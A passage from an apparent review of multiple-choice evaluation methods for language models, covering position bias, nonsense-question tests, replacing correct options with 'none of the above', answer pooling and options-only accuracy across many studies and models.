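|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model had by far the largest gap, but size did not reliably predict the gap among the others. When answering directly, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger one than DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning helped more consistently than size. When told to work step by step without examples, none of the eight models had a gap above 5.1 points. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction did little for GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing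 their measure of bias only from 5.5 to 4.5.

A model can have a small gap in English and a large one in another language. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested.

Li and colleagues also tried models in a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, and describe such models as nearly immune to position bias. This claim rests mainly on two models from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a smaller gap in thinking mode, while DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias to remove.

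### Questions without meaning

The examples in a prompt can give a model a new preference. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (February 2026) isolated this effect in *ABCD* with questions that nobody can answer. Their NonsenseQA has 1,000 questions of 5 to 20 random words each, with four options of one to six random words each. They chose the option that counts as correct at random, so a model that uses only the question and options should score about 25%.

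Researchers gave 13 open models five solved nonsense questions as examples, then a new one to answer. When they moved the correct answer to a particular position, they moved it in the examples as well. If the correct answer was D in all five examples, a model could therefore score well by choosing D again. Average accuracy across the orders ranged from 40.3% for Ministral-3-8B to 95.4% for GPT-OSS-20B, whose written reasoning referred openly to the answers in the examples.

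A high score shows that a model can do far better than chance without relevant knowledge if the examples follow a pattern. It does not show that the model would ignore the content of a real question, because following the examples is a sensible guess when the questions have no meaning. The results are less clear for the original order, in which the keys were evenly spread. The paper's text reports scores of around 25% for all models, but its results table lists 34.4% to 99.4%.

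To remove the labels as a cue, Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letter before each option with an identical dash and asked the model to repeat the full text of its choice. A small language model compared that text with each option and took the closest match as the answer. On NonsenseQA, average accuracy fell to between 26.8% and 54.0%. When they tried each change alone, requiring the full text reduced the bias more than replacing letters with dashes did. This is another reason to doubt that removing labels alone explains the result of the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo.

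On five real tests, the new protocol cut the variance in accuracy between option orders to about a third of its former level on average. In a timing test on one model, evaluation took about 3% longer. On CommonsenseQA, when the options were labelled with letters, the accuracy of Nemotron-3-Nano ranged from 63.9% to 94.4% depending on the position of the correct answers. When the options were marked with dashes and the model answered with an option's full text, accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.2%.

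The benefit varied between tests. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the variance did not change on average. In most of these tests, the correct answers in the examples moved along with those in the test questions, so the improvement reflects less copying from the examples as well as less attention to letters. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the examples stayed fixed, and the variance fell for 9 of the 13 models. The options still appear in some order, so the protocol cannot remove position bias, and Nowak and colleagues say they did not try to.

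### Why repeating the same prompt can mislead

A hypothetical test has 100 four-option questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four positions. A model knows the answers to 60 questions and picks the first option on the other 40. The first option is correct on ten of those 40, so the model scores 70%.

If an evaluator repeats the identical prompts five times, the model gives the same 100 answers each time. Its consistency is 100% and its reliability is 70%. Both figures suggest that the model isn't guessing on any of the questions, but it is guessing on 40 of them.

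Suppose the evaluator now shuffles the options before each run. The model still averages 70%, because the key comes first on about a quarter of the 40 unknown questions. But the option in first place usually changes between runs, so any two runs agree only on the 60 known questions and about ten of the others. Agreement therefore falls from 100% to 70%, and the share of questions answered correctly in all five runs falls to almost exactly 60%.

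Average accuracy does not reveal the problem in either case, and averages can also hide it in real models. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which one of three options lets the model abstain. Using a single fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between abstaining and answering when only the position of the options changed.

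The measures that Ok and colleagues use would reveal the problem in the invented test. Over four rotations, the model changes its answer on 40 questions, a flip rate of 0.4. On those questions it always picks whichever option is labelled A, whereas an even spread would give each letter a quarter of the answers. The standard deviation of the shares 1, 0, 0 and 0 is 0.433, and multiplying it by the flip rate gives 0.173. The letter shares over the whole test, 55% for A and 15% for each of the others, have the same standard deviation. Ok and colleagues proved that this product rule holds whenever each option appears equally often in each place. A bias score of 0.173 could therefore come from a few changing answers that all go to one letter, or from many changing answers with a weaker preference.

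Across their models and tests, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Within a test, answers changed mainly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's explanation and makes the invented model, which follows position only when it is unsure, plausible.

### Shuffling, rotating and requiring every order

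To detect these effects, an evaluator has to choose which option orders to test. The number of passes needed per question depends on the number of options.

| Scheme | 4 options | 6 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random orders | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclic rotation | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Every possible order | 24 | 720 | 3,628,800 |

Random shuffling takes no more computation than repeating the same prompt, and the evaluator can choose any number of runs. However, it balances the positions of the options only on average. With four random orders of four options, the correct answer never comes first on about 32% (0.75⁴) of questions. These imbalances mostly even out over a large test, but they make the results for single questions hard to interpret. Comparisons between models are fairer if every model is given the same shuffle, as in *AI Achieves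 a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested reasoning models on a law-school entrance exam.

Cyclic rotation moves every option one place along at each step and returns the last to the front, so A B C D becomes D A B C. Over a full rotation, each option appears in each place exactly once. In the invented test, the model gets every unknown question right in exactly one of the four rotations, and its average is exactly 70%. For SimpleBench's 213 six-option questions, a full rotation requires 1,278 answers, a fifth more than the 1,065 used for each published score.

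However, two options that start side by side are separated in only one of the four rotations, and GPT-4's answers in the 2023 experiments depended partly on how far apart the leading options were. The flip rate over the rotations can therefore be lower than the rate over all possible orders, though never higher. Adding the reverse of each rotation covers more arrangements but takes twice as many runs. Testing every order is practical for three or four options, but not for ten.

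Requiring a correct answer in every order makes the scoring stricter without extra runs. Under full rotation, the invented model scores 60%, the share of questions it knows.

Variation that has nothing to do with order also lowers the strict score. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, whatever the order, would get 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the questions right in all four rotations. To tell this apart from an order effect, the evaluator can also run the original order four times, which doubles the number of runs. If the model also gets about 81% of the questions right in all four identical runs, order does not explain the lower score. If it gets 95% right in all four identical runs but 81% in all four rotations, the difference comes from the order.

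## What happens when the correct option is removed?

In an ordinary multiple-choice test, one of the options is always right. A model can therefore score well by picking the option that looks most familiar or least wrong, without establishing that it is correct. This strategy fails when the correct option is removed. Suppose "None of the other answers" replaces 0 in the ice-cube question. A model that works out that the ice has melted will pick the new option because 0 is not listed. A model that only compares the listed numbers will probably pick 20.

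### "None of the others"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in every question of two tests with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. They kept the question text and the wrong options. They had first used a script to remove questions with options such as "all of the above", where the change would make no sense.

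The models took two tests, MMLU and UNED-Access 2024. MMLU has 13,346 usable questions in English and in a professional Spanish translation. UNED-Access 2024 has 950 usable questions at university-entrance level, written in Spanish and translated into English. It is unpublished, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The models answered without solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step. All 16 models in the results were less accurate when the correct option was removed. The table shows the results for six of them on the English versions.

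| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, key replaced | UNED-Access, original | UNED-Access, key replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

As a share of the original score, the average loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall of 46 points on MMLU, for example, is a loss of 53%. Comparing models by this measure can mislead. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest loss on MMLU, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues take as a sign of stronger reasoning, but o3-mini scored higher on both versions. Llama-2-7B lost a smaller share than GPT-4o mainly because its original score of 29% was already barely above chance.

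GPT-3.5-turbo's 9% is far below chance, so the model must have been avoiding the new option.

### WiCkeD leaves most keys in place

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removes one option at random from each question and adds "None of the above" to the end of the list. In a four-option question, the correct option has a one-in-four chance of being removed. "None of the above" is the right answer only when that happens.

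They tested 18 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on six benchmarks. The models' scores fell by 12.1 points on average, compared with about 36 points for the models in *None of the Others* on English MMLU. Three imaginary models show why the two designs give such different results on four-option questions.

| Model | Original | None of the Others | WiCkeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer and can reject wrong options | 100% | 100% | 100% |
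| Knows every answer but never picks "none" | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Knows nothing and picks "none" whenever it can | 25% | 100% | 25% |

A model could get full marks on *None of the Others* just by noticing that "none" is always right. That strategy doesn't help on WiCkeD, but WiCkeD requires the model to reject every other option on only a quarter of the questions. On the rest, the model can still recognize the correct answer, and it has one fewer real distractor to rule out.

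Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, measured these two situations separately, using 28 models and MMLU questions that they had judged suitable. The models averaged 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the key and 67.4% when it replaced a distractor. Mixing the last two in WiCkeD's proportions gives

0.25 × 35.0 + 0.75 × 67.4 = 59.3%,

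which is 14.5 points below the original score. That is close to WiCkeD's 12.1, even though the models and questions were different. About two thirds of the calculated drop comes from the quarter of questions that lost their key.

Elhady and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason lose fewer points when the correct option is removed. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, 19.7 points, while a Qwen model of the same size that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.3. However, the second model scored 14 points lower before the removal, and the two were only 1.5 points apart afterward. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference on the three benchmarks based on MMLU, where the average loss was 5.2 points with reasoning and 5.6 without.

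### Failing to notice or following instructions

Both designs still give the model something correct to choose. In *When All Options Are Wrong* (2024), Góral and Wiśnios instead gave each question two wrong options, and the standard prompt gave no hint that both were wrong. They counted a reply as correct if the model said that neither option was right, declined to answer or gave the true answer. On simple addition, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100% when one of the options was right and 14.0% when neither was. Claude 3 Opus fell from 91.4% to 8.7%.

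A model can fail this test because it does not detect that both options are wrong, or because it detects this but still follows the instruction to pick one. Changing the prompt helps to separate these causes. When Góral and Wiśnios added a warning that the answer might not be among the options, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 14.0% to 88.1%. The sums were no easier, so the model was able to identify most of the faulty questions when warned. GPT-4o's score fell from 6.7% to 0.4% with the warning.

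Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 54.7% to 88.8% when the prompt included an instruction to choose exactly one option, even though this instruction should have made refusals rarer.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) replaced the numeric options with words such as "chair" and "apple" in *Wait, that's not an option*, a longer version of the study. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, whereas Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B never did. A model that can add two-digit numbers is unlikely to have mistaken "chair" for the sum, so the models that picked a word were more likely following instructions. Models objected to the options more often when the researchers removed the usual instruction to "Respond solely with A or B".

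Training models to follow instructions may make them worse at handling questions with no correct option, but the evidence is mixed. With the standard prompt, Qwen2-Math-7B handled 99% of the faulty sums correctly before instruction training and 16% afterwards. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after further training on human preferences.

### Removing the key from questions a model can answer

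A model that picks a wrong option after the correct one is removed may never have known the answer. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) therefore counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original version. They used 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, removed the correct option from the ten choices, and instructed the model to write ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct.

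Gemini 3 Flash still picked a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. Neither a lack of permission to abstain nor simple ignorance explains these errors well. The models ran at low or medium reasoning settings, so more thinking time might have prevented some errors.

The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule and said that abstaining was allowed, Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time. Some of those choices may have been reasonable. The rule gave four points for a correct answer, took away one for a wrong one and gave zero for abstaining. If a model thinks that an option has probability p of being right, it can expect

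4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

points from choosing it. That is more than zero whenever p is above 20%, and the model had not been told that the key was missing.

If the models had been weighing risks this way, the size of the penalty should have affected their choices. A penalty of half a point lowers the threshold to 11%, and a penalty of two points raises it to 33%. Kim and Jung tried both while keeping the instruction to abstain when nothing was correct, and the rate of wrong choices hardly changed for most models. Because the instruction was so direct, the models may have been following its wording and ignoring the scores.

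The problem seems to be worse outside mathematics. Of the questions it had reliably solved, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% in mathematics and 42.2% in a smaller set covering many MMLU subjects. The questions in the smaller set had fewer options and differed in other ways, so the subject may not account for the whole gap.

### Does a drop in accuracy show memorization?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that models partly answer from memory. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from medical exam questions. They argue that both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score. On 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%.

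But the two versions require slightly different reasoning. A doctor may know that reassurance is the right treatment without being certain that the other three treatments are wrong. Choosing "none of the others" can require that extra certainty, whether or not the doctor has seen the question before.

A larger drop on questions that a model is likely to have seen would be more direct evidence of memorization. The average loss was seven percentage points larger on the public MMLU than on the private UNED-Access, but the tests cover different subjects, and some UNED-Access questions have three options instead of four. The abstract of *None of the Others* also reports larger drops in the original language than in translation, which would fit with memorized wording. However, the average drops in the paper are larger in translation, at 58.4% compared with 56.9% in English on MMLU, and 50.2% compared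 with 49.8% in Spanish on UNED-Access.

#### A learned dislike of "none of the above"

Exams often include "none of the above", but it is seldom the correct answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned this from their training data, which would explain the scores below chance. A model could learn this pattern from exams in general without having memorized the question being tested.

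Tam and colleagues found that training can change how a model treats "None of the above". They trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option, sometimes as the correct answer and sometimes as a distractor. When "none" was correct, the model scored 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for a version trained only on ordinary questions. The two versions scored almost the same on ordinary questions (63.6% and 63.2%), so the gain did not come simply from learning more about the subjects. Much of the original drop must therefore have come from how the model treated the new option. But when "none" was wrong, the model scored 54.7%, compared with 64.1% for the other version, which suggests that the training had also made it too willing to choose "none", rather than just teaching it to check the other options more carefully.

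How often models choose "none of the above" also depends on the other options, so a fixed bias against the phrase cannot be the whole explanation. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When no other option was correct, the models chose "none of the above" 93 to 100% of the time if the other options were random and 79 to 88% of the time if they were HotpotQA's own distractors. On legal cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they chose it only 7 to 37% of the time.

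Models can be especially prone to choosing well-known names. According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B got only 3.2% right on a set of questions where "None of the Above" was the answer, and it usually chose a popular name instead. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports a similar weakness in video models, which gave "None of the above" almost no probability even when it was correct.

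#### Questions with a second-best answer

When the correct option is removed, one of the remaining options may still be a reasonable answer. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct option is "a fetus", but if it is removed, a sensible person might well choose the distractor "an embryo", which is the stage just before.

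Many questions have a defensible second choice, which makes them unsuitable for removing the correct option. Tam and colleagues, with help from GPT-4o, judged that an average of 73% of questions in science and technical subjects were suitable, but only 50% in the social sciences. These shares are rough, because GPT-4o's judgments matched a person's on 72.4% of a sample. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used 13,346 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, which must include many with a defensible second choice. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 medical questions and kept only 68. Elhady and colleagues used a classifier to find questions with a second-best answer, about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged.

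Selecting questions carefully makes the drop smaller but does not eliminate it. On the questions that Tam and colleagues considered suitable, the average score still fell by 53%, close to the 57% in *None of the Others*. Kim and Jung excluded 119 of their 1,237 mathematics questions, including one where the equivalent ratio 15:60 remained after they removed 1:4. These exclusions reduced GPT-5's rate of wrong choices from 13.5% to 10.2%.

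A missing answer is also easier to notice in some subjects than in others. In experiments by Tam and colleagues, accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. In mathematics, a solver can calculate the result and then look for it in the list. In business ethics, the solver often has to compare the options, and it is harder to say that the best one is not good enough.

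#### People find it difficult too

Tam and colleagues compare their results with a classroom experiment by DiBattista and others, in which students' average score fell by about a third, from 61.4% to 41.8%, when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The 28 models' scores fell by about half. The questions were different, so this does not show that models are worse at the task than people.

People can also overlook "none of the above" when they know the answer. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, describes an earlier experiment in which people did better with no options than with a list where "none of the above" was correct. Little's own experiments replaced a distractor with "none of the above" as a wrong option, which did not significantly change performance. In the first, participants scored 53% with it and 56% without it.

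Models' accuracy fell by 38.8 points when "none" was the correct answer, but by only 6.4 when it was a distractor. People who had not memorized the questions had broadly the same difficulty, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a model has memorized them and better evidence that it has trouble rejecting a list of options that are all wrong.

### Answer pooling

Another way to make recognition harder is to keep the correct option but mix it with answers to related questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) introduced this method, called answer pooling. It shuffles all the options from several questions about the same passage, image or video into one list. The model has to match each question to an option and can use each option only once.

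Five questions with four options each make a shared list of 20 options. A guesser's chance of getting all five right is one in 4⁵ = 1,024 in the ordinary format, but one in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 with the shared list.

The table shows results for QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The last two columns come from a version in which the researchers removed the correct option from two of every five questions. These columns show the share of those unanswerable questions that a model answered anyway, so lower is better.

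| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, shared list | Key deleted, shared list | Key deleted, ordinary list with "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 67.7% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 99.3% | 52.2% |
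| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 87.7% | 44.0% |

Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the "elimination credit". They argue that it measures how much a model gained in the ordinary format by ruling out wrong options instead of recognizing the correct one. That interpretation is too narrow, because even a model that never uses elimination has more chances to misjudge an option when the list is longer, as in the tests with up to a hundred options.

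A control experiment rules out the length of the list as the cause. The control lists still had 20 options, but every distractor was the correct answer to a question about some other passage, so most of the options were irrelevant. All 11 text models scored at least as well on these lists as in the ordinary format. Some of the plausible distractors in the real lists may also have been correct. Three screening models checked 1,500 questions, and for 113 of them (7.5%), at least two of the models found another acceptable answer.

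#### Deleting answers from the shared list

The researchers removed the correct option from some questions and told the models to write "none" whenever the answer was not in the list. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the questions that still had an answer, at 75.0% and 75.3%. But Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 27.8% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 69.8%, a difference that ordinary accuracy would not have shown.

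Printing "none of these" as an option made every model decline more often. In the clearest comparison, which used ordinary lists for both conditions, Qwen3-32B answered 77.7% of the unanswerable questions when only the instructions allowed "none", and 52.2% when it was also one of the options. Listing the phrase helped, even if the model may tend to avoid choosing it. However, most models also wrongly declined more answerable questions when the option was printed. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly declined 27.0% of them with the printed option, compared with 14.4% with the shared list.

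All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They might handle missing answers better in normal use.

#### Taking away the passage

A shared list could be harder for a model without requiring it to read the passage. To check whether models needed the passage, Eltahir and colleagues deleted it and kept the questions and options. This differs from measuring options-only accuracy because the model can still see the question.

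On RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams, removing the passage lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 43% in the ordinary format and 37% with the shared answer list, so the shared list did not make the models depend more on the passage. In the ordinary format, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% with the passage and 67.4% without it, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

QuALITY had the same problem before the researchers filtered its questions. They discarded 49.7% of 3,972 questions because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the passage. If all three models had been guessing, this would have happened on only 15.6% of the questions.

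## Can the options give the answer away?

A model can still find clues in the question when the reading passage is removed, so a stricter check removes the question too and shows only the options. The model's score on this version is its options-only accuracy, which should be at chance level if the options contain no clues. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this check with four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. They compared each score with a majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct in the test. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a text, Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% without the text, 33 points above the baseline.

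The models might have seen the tests in training and remembered the answers. To check, the researchers restored the stem and made the options useless by omitting them, leaving them blank or printing the key four times. A model could then do well only by remembering the correct letter. Just one score beat the baseline, by very little, so memorized letters are an unlikely explanation. But a model that remembered the wording of the key and not its letter would fail this check, and could still recognize the key when shown the real options.

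The researchers then had each model guess the missing question from the options and answer its own guess. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as picking an option directly. They read 50 ARC cases in which Llama chose the correct option this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 18 of those 43 questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. They also read 50 cases in which Llama chose a wrong option, and none of those guessed questions matched the original. Llama could therefore sometimes work out the original question, but not often enough to explain its whole score.

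### Four kinds of help

When the stem is visible, the options can help in more ways. For example, *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for a multiple-choice specialist, with instructions to rule out options with the wrong sign, units or size, substitute options back into the problem, and watch for distractors based on typical mistakes.

Suppose a question asks which whole number solves x³ + x = 68, with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6. A solver can eliminate 5 and 6 because 5³ is already 125. Substituting 4 gives 64 + 4 = 68, so the solver gets full marks without knowing how to solve a cubic equation.

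A solver can also check a result against the list of options. On the ice-cube question, a solver who gets a total of 15 can see that it isn't listed. The option 0 might even prompt a solver to wonder how the pan could be empty, and so think of melting.

The fourth kind of help comes from how distractors are written. Writers often change one detail of the correct answer at a time. Suppose the options are "1905 in Bern", "1905 in Zurich", "1915 in Bern" and "1905 in Vienna". The most common year is 1905 and the most common city is Bern, so "1905 in Bern" is a good guess even without seeing the question. Differences in style can also give the answer away. In HellaSwag, for example, people wrote the correct continuations and a model wrote the distractors.

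### Showing the options before or after the reasoning

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) measured how much models gain from the options, across 27 models and 15 tests. Its main conditions differ in what the model is shown while it reasons.

| Condition | What the model sees while reasoning | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options, without the stem | Picks an option |
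| Free answer | The stem, without options | Writes its own answer |
| Options first | The stem and the options | Picks an option |
| Options last | The stem, and the options only afterwards | Picks an option at once |

In a further set of conditions, "none of the above" replaced one option, which was sometimes the key.

Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options first than when they answered freely. The gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% with free answers and could gain at most 22.7 points.

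Some of any such gap is luck, since a model can guess only when it has options. Raman and colleagues subtract the expected luck and call the remainder exploitation. With m options, their formula is equivalent to

E = options-first score − [free score + (1 − free score)/m].

A model that scores 60% with free answers should score 60 + 40/4 = 70% with four options if it guesses at random on the rest. If it scores 92%, its exploitation is 22 points. o3's exploitation can't exceed 17 points on four-option questions, however well it uses the options. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options first, so differences in exploitation between them mostly reflect their free-answer scores.

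The simplest explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the nearest option. This accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with the options. The share was much higher for some other models, reaching 86% for Gemma-3 12B. Strict grading may also explain part of the gap. A program compared each free answer with the key as a number or formula, so it could reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

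Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-answer performance if models reason only before they see the options. Reasoning models are hard to test this way because they start reasoning again when the options appear. The researchers could switch off this second round of reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which gained more from seeing the options early than any of the non-reasoning models did.

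### What models do without the question

In the options-only condition, every reasoning model that Raman and colleagues tested beat every non-reasoning model. The two groups also differ in age and training, so this doesn't prove that reasoning made the difference. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) makes a closer comparison by running the same 12 models with and without reasoning on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering 285 subjects. With the full question, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test. With only the options, it did so in 15, and the gains were smaller. Giving GPT-5 mini more time to reason also helped only slightly.

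Even so, all 12 models scored well above chance without the stem, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. To find out how, one of the researchers classified the strategies in 180 reasoning traces from three models. Some were superficial, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for what several options had in common or tried to guess the question. Superficial strategies were more common when the model got the answer wrong.

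When a model guessed the question from the options alone and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong answer, the figures were 9% and 13%. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that a model that reconstructs the question and then answers it uses much of the knowledge the item was meant to test. On this view, a high options-only score does not by itself show that a test is faulty.

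The difference between 83% and 9% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model may choose an option first and then generate a question to fit it. If that option is the key, the question is more likely to match the original, even if the model chose the option for a poor reason. The traces did pass several checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned clues that the researchers had planted. These checks show that the traces fit the answers, but not that the traces record how the model reached them.

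Whether this kind of success is a fault also depends on what the test is for. Recognizing the one true statement in a list is relevant evidence that a model knows some chemistry. But if the test is meant to predict how well the model answers people who provide no list, the options give it help that it won't have then.

Some items are clearly faulty. In one, the question is what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given the options without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

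### Filtering a law exam

An obvious remedy is to discard the items that a model can answer without the stem. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov tried this with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate-court judges. Most options are complete legal statements that a reader can judge without the stem. For example, one question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording of the law.

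Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the answer options for each item, eight times in random orders, and chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would be expected to do so on 0.2 items in the whole exam. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku answered correctly at least five times and a few with too many unreadable replies, which left 8,128 items.

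Ovcharov then gave other models the options of the remaining items, once each. A model can score above 25% just by favoring the letter that is most often correct, so Ovcharov calculated the score each model's letter preferences would produce. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29%. Its A choices would give it 0.92 × 0.29 = 26.7%, and its other choices would bring the total to 28.7%.

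| Model | Options-only accuracy | Expected from letter preferences | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The filter worked for Haiku but left GPT-5.6 able to answer half the exam without seeing the questions. An invented test of 100 four-option items shows why. A weaker model recognizes the key from the options on 20 items, and a stronger model recognizes those 20 and 30 more. Both guess on the rest. Removing the 20 items lowers the weaker model's score to 25%. The stronger model still recognizes 30 of the remaining 80 keys and gets about 12 or 13 of the other 50 by guessing, for a score of 53%. Filtering with the stronger model would help, but only until a better one was released. Ovcharov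 suggests filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test.

The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models could have memorized it. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it, since nobody can work out an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But neither model was more likely to pick the correct answer from the options alone when it could reproduce the item's wrong options.

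Reasoning does not seem to explain the high scores either. Ovcharov told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work step by step on 400 of the filtered items. When the model was shown the question, its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Without the question, it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Replacing the distractors with real law

If a model can spot distractors because they misstate the law, distractors that state it correctly should be harder to spot. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 items with the correct answers to other questions from the same branch of law, matched for type and length. When Sonnet 4.6 saw only the options, its accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. When it also saw the question, its accuracy fell much less, from 79.2% to 74.6%, or about nine items.

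The small second drop suggests that Sonnet did not rely heavily on spotting bad law when it could read the question. However, the new distractors answer other questions, so they may be easier to reject when the model can see the question being asked. That could have made the drop smaller.

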